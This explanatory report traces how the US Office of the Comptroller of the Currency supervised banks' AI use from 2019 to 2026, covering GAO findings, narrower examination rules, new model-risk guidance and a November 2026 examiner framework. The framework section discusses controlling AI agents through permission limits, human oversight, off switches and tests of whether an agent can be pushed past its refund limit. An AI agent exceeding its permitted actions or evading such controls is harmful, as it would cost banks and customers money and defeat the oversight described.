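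The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later gave a rare public account of how the OCC examined AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on May 19, 2025, draws on the regulators' guidance and internal documents and on interviews with officials from seven financial regulators, banks, industry groups, consumer advocates and technology companies.

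OCC officials told the GAO that they would typically review AI as part of a broader examination if they found it relevant during planning. How closely they looked depended on how much AI the bank used and how it managed the risks. The OCC had also written internal material to help examiners identify and assess banks' use of AI.

From 2019 to 2023, the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks. It issued no matters requiring attention (MRAs) but gave the banks observations and recommendations. Many of the banks managed the risks of their AI models satisfactorily, but some had risk assessments that did not explicitly capture AI's distinctive features, and some had classified their AI models as low risk.

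That classification matters because banks may test low-risk models less often and govern them less strictly. For example, a model that chooses which customers receive a credit card offer may seem low risk because a poor choice costs the bank little, yet it could systematically leave out people of a particular race. The banks gave reasons for their low ratings, but the OCC recommended that they also consider compliance, operational and reputational risks. All seven banks provided limited information on how they checked their models for bias, and the OCC planned to keep looking into this.

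The OCC had issued 17 AI-related MRAs across all the banks it supervises since fiscal year 2020, or about three a year. The GAO did not break this number down by year or subject, or say how many MRAs the OCC had issued in total.

GAO analysts also compared the banking agencies' model risk guidance with an AI risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. One analyst scored whether the guidance reflected each of the framework's 72 subcategories of good practice fully, partly or not at all, and a second checked the scores. The analysts concluded that the guidance generally matched the framework. They compared only the written guidance and did not measure how well examiners or banks applied it.

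### Why the OCC said so little about AI models

Perhaps the OCC left AI out of the entries on models and fair lending because its general rules already covered it. OCC officials gave the GAO much the same explanation that Greenfield had given Congress in 2022, pointing to the guidance on model risk and third parties. The plan's wording is consistent with this explanation, since those entries don't mention any other modeling technique either.

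General rules leave a lot to each bank's judgment. Some banks had classified AI models as low risk, and those models could go without close scrutiny even though the guidance applied to them. The plan's two entries on models would not have corrected this, since they concern credit losses and interest rates. The OCC added no special instruction for the AI models banks use for fraud detection, customer service and credit decisions.

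Another explanation is that AI was a low priority. Seventeen MRAs in more than five years is a small number for about a thousand institutions, but it could mean either that examiners seldom looked or that banks used AI cautiously. The GAO found some evidence of caution. Banks were avoiding generative AI where they needed high accuracy, and mostly used it to help their own employees. The OCC's other work also suggests that it did not simply lack interest in AI. It spent four years on the review of large banks, and on October 7, 2024, six days after it released the plan, it invited academics to submit research on AI in banking.

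Both explanations are probably partly right. The general rules explain why the OCC saw no need for a separate AI entry, but not why it singled out fintechs, which its general guidance on third parties also covered. The OCC probably treated fintechs differently because the harm was already visible in 2024. More than 100,000 people had lost access to their savings through Synapse, whereas Hsu said in June that the financial impact of AI-enabled fraud had generally been manageable so far.

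## Changes under Rodney Hood and Jonathan Gould

Rodney Hood took over from Hsu in February 2025, with more than seven months of the fiscal year left, and inherited the plan Hsu had issued in October. By the end of March, the OCC had dropped two of the plan's topics and loosened its procedure for crypto. These steps were not aimed at AI, but one limits what examiners can raise about AI.

### Hood's changes to the fiscal 2025 priorities

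In March 2025, the OCC stopped examining banks for reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will make a bank lose customers or money. The fiscal 2025 plan had listed reputation among the risks of working with outside firms, so examiners who reviewed a fintech partnership now had to leave it out. They could still ask whether the fintech kept accurate records and treated customers lawfully. The banking agencies turned the change into a rule in April 2026. RegAlert (2026) reported that in June they reissued fifteen joint guidance documents, on subjects from cyber risk to subprime lending, without references to reputation risk.

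After reviewing AI at seven large banks, the OCC recommended that banks consider reputational risk when rating their models. Examiners can no longer cite that risk. The change matters little for a marketing model that leaves out customers of one race, because that is a compliance problem anyway, but it matters more for a chatbot that gives customers correct information while insulting them.

Also in March 2025, in a change unrelated to AI, the OCC withdrew its principles on climate-related financial risk. Examiners would have used them to judge a bank's work under the plan's climate risk heading.

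The crypto change affected the fiscal 2025 plan less, since that plan doesn't mention crypto. Its closest entry, "Enterprise change management", lists distributed ledgers among its examples, and examiners could still use it. When the OCC withdrew Interpretive Letter 1179, it ended the check for written permission that the fiscal 2023 plan had included. As with AI, banks could now begin an activity before examiners reviewed it.

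Hood gave remarks on AI in April 2025, and in May the OCC requested information on how community banks were digitalizing their products and operations. Neither action imposed requirements on banks or changed the plan's single reference to AI.

### No public plan for fiscal 2026 or 2027

Jonathan Gould became Comptroller on July 15, 2025, eleven weeks before fiscal year 2026 began. Searches found no public operating plan for fiscal 2026 or 2027. The OCC's list of bulletins from February 17 to December 2, 2026 does not include one, and neither do its news releases from January 5 to August 6, 2026.

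This is weak evidence that the OCC abolished the plan. The OCC released earlier plans between late September and mid-October, and those news releases cover neither autumn. The OCC may also have written a plan and kept it internal. If there is no public plan, a bank has to work out the year's priorities from the OCC's rules, bulletins and risk reports.

### Examinations under Gould

Those documents point to fewer and narrower examinations, especially for smaller banks. Since October 2025 the OCC has had three separate supervision units for community banks, regional and midsize institutions, and the largest banks. It also counts many more banks as community banks. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Fall 2025* (2025) generally used the term for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. A year later the limit was $30 billion, according to Newsroom America.

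A bank with $20 billion in assets therefore benefits from several measures that the OCC designed for community banks. The OCC ended community bank examinations that its own policy required but the law did not. It still conducts the full examination required by law, though more banks now qualify for the 18-month cycle. In September 2026 the OCC also limited examiner days, the unit it uses to plan examination time. An examiner who wants to spend a week on a bank's AI tools now has to take that time from other work.

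The OCC also has fewer people. The Treasury's figures imply a cut of 715 full-time staff, or about a fifth, between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. The figures cover all staff, so they don't show how many examiners or model specialists left.

The rule on matters requiring attention (MRAs) is probably the most important change for AI, because it limits what examiners can do once they find a problem. The OCC and the FDIC adopted it on August 27, 2026. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported that it directs examiners to material financial risks and limits "lookbacks", or reviews of the past. The OCC revised its enforcement manuals the same day. It may now take action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not prompt a similar response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and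 Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. It also published its examiners' manual on MRAs for the first time.

Suppose a large bank has rated its AI fraud filter low risk and has not tested it for two years. Under the 2019 handbook, an examiner could have written an MRA about the weak governance alone. Now the examiner has to find a violation of law, or show that the filter's failures have caused or threaten material financial harm. Material harm will be hard to show if the filter misses an extra $3 million of fraud a year at a bank that earns $5 billion. AI-related MRAs were already rare under the old standard, and the new one will probably lead to fewer for the same conduct.

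The OCC has meanwhile encouraged banks to adopt new technology. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) warned that too little investment in new technologies, products and services might present "material risks" to a bank's long-term performance and viability. The operations entry in Hsu's last plan had already listed lack of investment in technology as a concern, but under Gould the OCC put it near the top of its public summary of risks. In spring 2026 the OCC described AI as a way to keep banks of all sizes "relevant and competitive", and mentioned generative and agentic AI as new ways to automate operations and customer service.

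### The 2026 guidance on model risk

For years the OCC answered questions about AI by pointing to its general guidance on models. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that guidance with a new version that excludes the newest kinds of AI.

In the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew four documents:

- the 2011 guidance;
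- the handbook booklet on model risk, in which the OCC had discussed AI for its examiners;
- a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance;
- a 2021 joint statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering.

The new guidance still covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A machine-learning credit score would normally meet the definition.

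The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, in the agencies' words, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a lender used a conventional machine-learning score and a language model that summarized applicants' bank statements, the guidance would cover the score but not the summaries, even if both influenced the same loan.

The guidance applies to banks of every size, but the agencies expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. In 2025, the OCC had told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. No bank will face supervisory criticism simply for failing to follow the new guidance.

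The OCC justified the change as a way to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examinations. There is also a technical case for leaving language models out. A bank can test a credit score by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. A language model is harder to test because it may word its answer differently each time, its vendor may update it without the bank's involvement, and there may be no single correct answer to compare with. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rigid use of the old framework had created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption.

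The same article criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Banks must still operate safely, so examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its generative AI and who can challenge it. The bank would have to answer without knowing what standard the examiner had in mind. The article adds that the Government Accountability Office found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, despite its label. It warns that calling the new document guidance may not remove the expectations behind it either.

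The warning about labels is less persuasive than the warning about the gap. Besides choosing a label, the agencies explicitly ruled out criticism for noncompliance, and the August rule later made it harder for examiners to turn concerns into formal findings. But the gap existed, and the agencies partly acknowledged it by planning to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The OCC's list of bulletins shows no such request up to December 2, 2026.

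The exclusion also weakens the argument that existing guidance on models and third parties already covered AI. Greenfield made that argument to Congress in 2022, and OCC officials later made it to the GAO. It still holds for a conventional fraud model at a large bank, but for a chatbot built on a language model, only the part about third-party guidance holds.

The guidance on third parties may change too. The OCC proposed new guidance on September 11, 2026, and extended the comment period on November 13, so the 2023 guidance probably still applied in early December. Also on September 11, the OCC issued a joint statement on supervising certain services of core providers, the companies that run the main account systems of many small banks. Small banks are likely to get some of their AI as features of these systems, so how closely regulators supervise the providers could matter more to these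 banks than guidance on models.

### The November 2026 framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026 with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence" (SI). US agencies have used this term for AI since an executive order of September 29, 2026, and it implies no particular level of capability. The OCC (2026) said it had prepared the framework with the help of SI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

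The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance still covers other AI models. It has sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and vendor risk, grouped into six "pillars". The table applies them to an imaginary AI agent that answers customers' complaints about account fees and can refund up to $50. The questions in the table are illustrations, not the OCC's wording.

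| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the bank permits | Can the agent only refund fees, or can it also change a customer's address? |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | How much could it pay out wrongly in a day, and could the bank get the money back? |
| Control | Safeguards against improper or unsafe actions | Which refunds must an employee approve first? |
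| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Who sees the daily totals, and which executive answers for them? |
| Resilience | Containing a failure while business continues | Who can switch the agent off, and who handles complaints then? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did someone independent last try to get a refund above the limit? |

The OCC's main principle is that controls may need to be stronger where failure or misuse would do more harm. A bank may classify its uses of AI by their possible consequences, the amount of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how far the bank lets the system act on its own. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents.

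This resembles Hsu's June 2024 warning about AI that acts on its own. The OCC left that idea out of the fiscal 2025 plan, but a version of it appeared in guidance for examiners two years later, under a Comptroller with a very different approach to supervision. It is unclear whether the staff took it from Hsu, since anyone who thinks about software that can move money is likely to reach a similar view.

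Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains in more detail how the components deal with agents. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document who or what can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a human must review its work or suspend it. The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

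If the refund agent handles 3,000 complaints a day, requiring approval for each refund would take away most of the agent's value. The bank might instead have one employee approve only unusual refunds, and another watch the totals and stop the agent if they doubled. Prior approval would make more sense for an agent that sends business customers' wire transfers, which can be hard to reverse. Morrison Foerster's list of factors includes both volume and reversibility.

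The framework also treats an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. An agent that can read only one account at a time exposes less data to a criminal than one that can search the whole customer database. The framework extends to agents the bank doesn't own, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in to pay bills. The bank can't test or switch off such an assistant, so it would have to rely on controls over its own channels.

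### AI within the existing risk categories

The OCC reasons that AI creates or changes risks that banks already manage, so examiners should not treat it as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate "risk appetite", or acceptable level of risk, for it. For example, if an AI lending tool approves too many weak borrowers, the bank has a credit problem, and the people who manage credit risk should deal with it.

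This avoids having a new AI department fill in forms while the lending department assumes that someone else is checking the tool. The disadvantage is that nobody may see risks that span the bank, such as several departments' dependence on one language model, which the "enterprise-wide view" in the fiscal 2025 plan could have revealed. The framework only partly addresses this. Examiners can consider how one use of AI depends on others, and a bank's internal reports may cover concentrations, but the OCC said it was not implying any requirement to add up AI risk across the bank.

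### What the framework asks of banks

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework is a resource for examiners and formally sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners are to adjust their work to the importance of each use of AI and, at community banks, to the bank's size and complexity. Most of the framework's suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do.

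Lawyers have nevertheless told banks to prepare, as they did with the operating plans. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reported that Alexander Boyd, an attorney at the law firm Polsinelli, advised banks to document what their AI tools are allowed to do, what customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. Boyd thought reviewing controls, vendor contracts and incident plans was particularly important where AI agents can change account records or carry out transactions.

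This seems sensible, because an examiner who has the framework will probably ask about the things in it. But a bank that answers badly has not violated the framework, and an MRA would still have to meet the August standard. An agent that can send large payments and has no working off switch might meet that standard, but a poorly documented drafting tool almost certainly would not. The gap that American Banker's article described is therefore narrower for examiners, who now have questions to ask, than for banks, which still have no OCC guidance addressed to them on managing generative AI.

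### How the framework compares with the plans

In each of the three operating plans, the OCC gave AI a word or two in a list of examples. The framework runs to about 16 pages and includes a glossary and a method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. It also covers systems that get worse after a bank has finished introducing them, which the fiscal 2025 entry on change management tended to miss. Performance monitoring is one of the sixteen components, and it covers both average results and rare events that could do serious harm.

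An operating plan listed the subjects examiners were to concentrate on in a given year. The framework gives examiners a way to examine AI if they decide to, but it does not require them to examine it at any particular bank or specify how much time to spend. Its extra detail therefore does not show that AI became a higher priority. The framework is more fairly compared with the handbook booklet on model risk, which the OCC withdrew in April, and with the internal material on AI that the GAO mentioned in 2025. It provides far more public detail about AI agents than either, and the OCC intends to update it regularly as the technology changes.

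On November 12, 2026, eight days after the framework, the OCC published its *Semiannual Risk Perspective* for fall 2026. According to Newsroom America, the OCC wrote that banks of all sizes were exploring AI and could use it to improve efficiency, internal controls, analysis and customized services. It stressed that criminals and other outside attackers with advanced AI make cyberattacks and fraud a greater concern. The OCC also reported that bank profits in the first half of the year were the highest in more than two decades, and that it was continuing to "reset its risk tolerance" and focus supervision on material financial risk.
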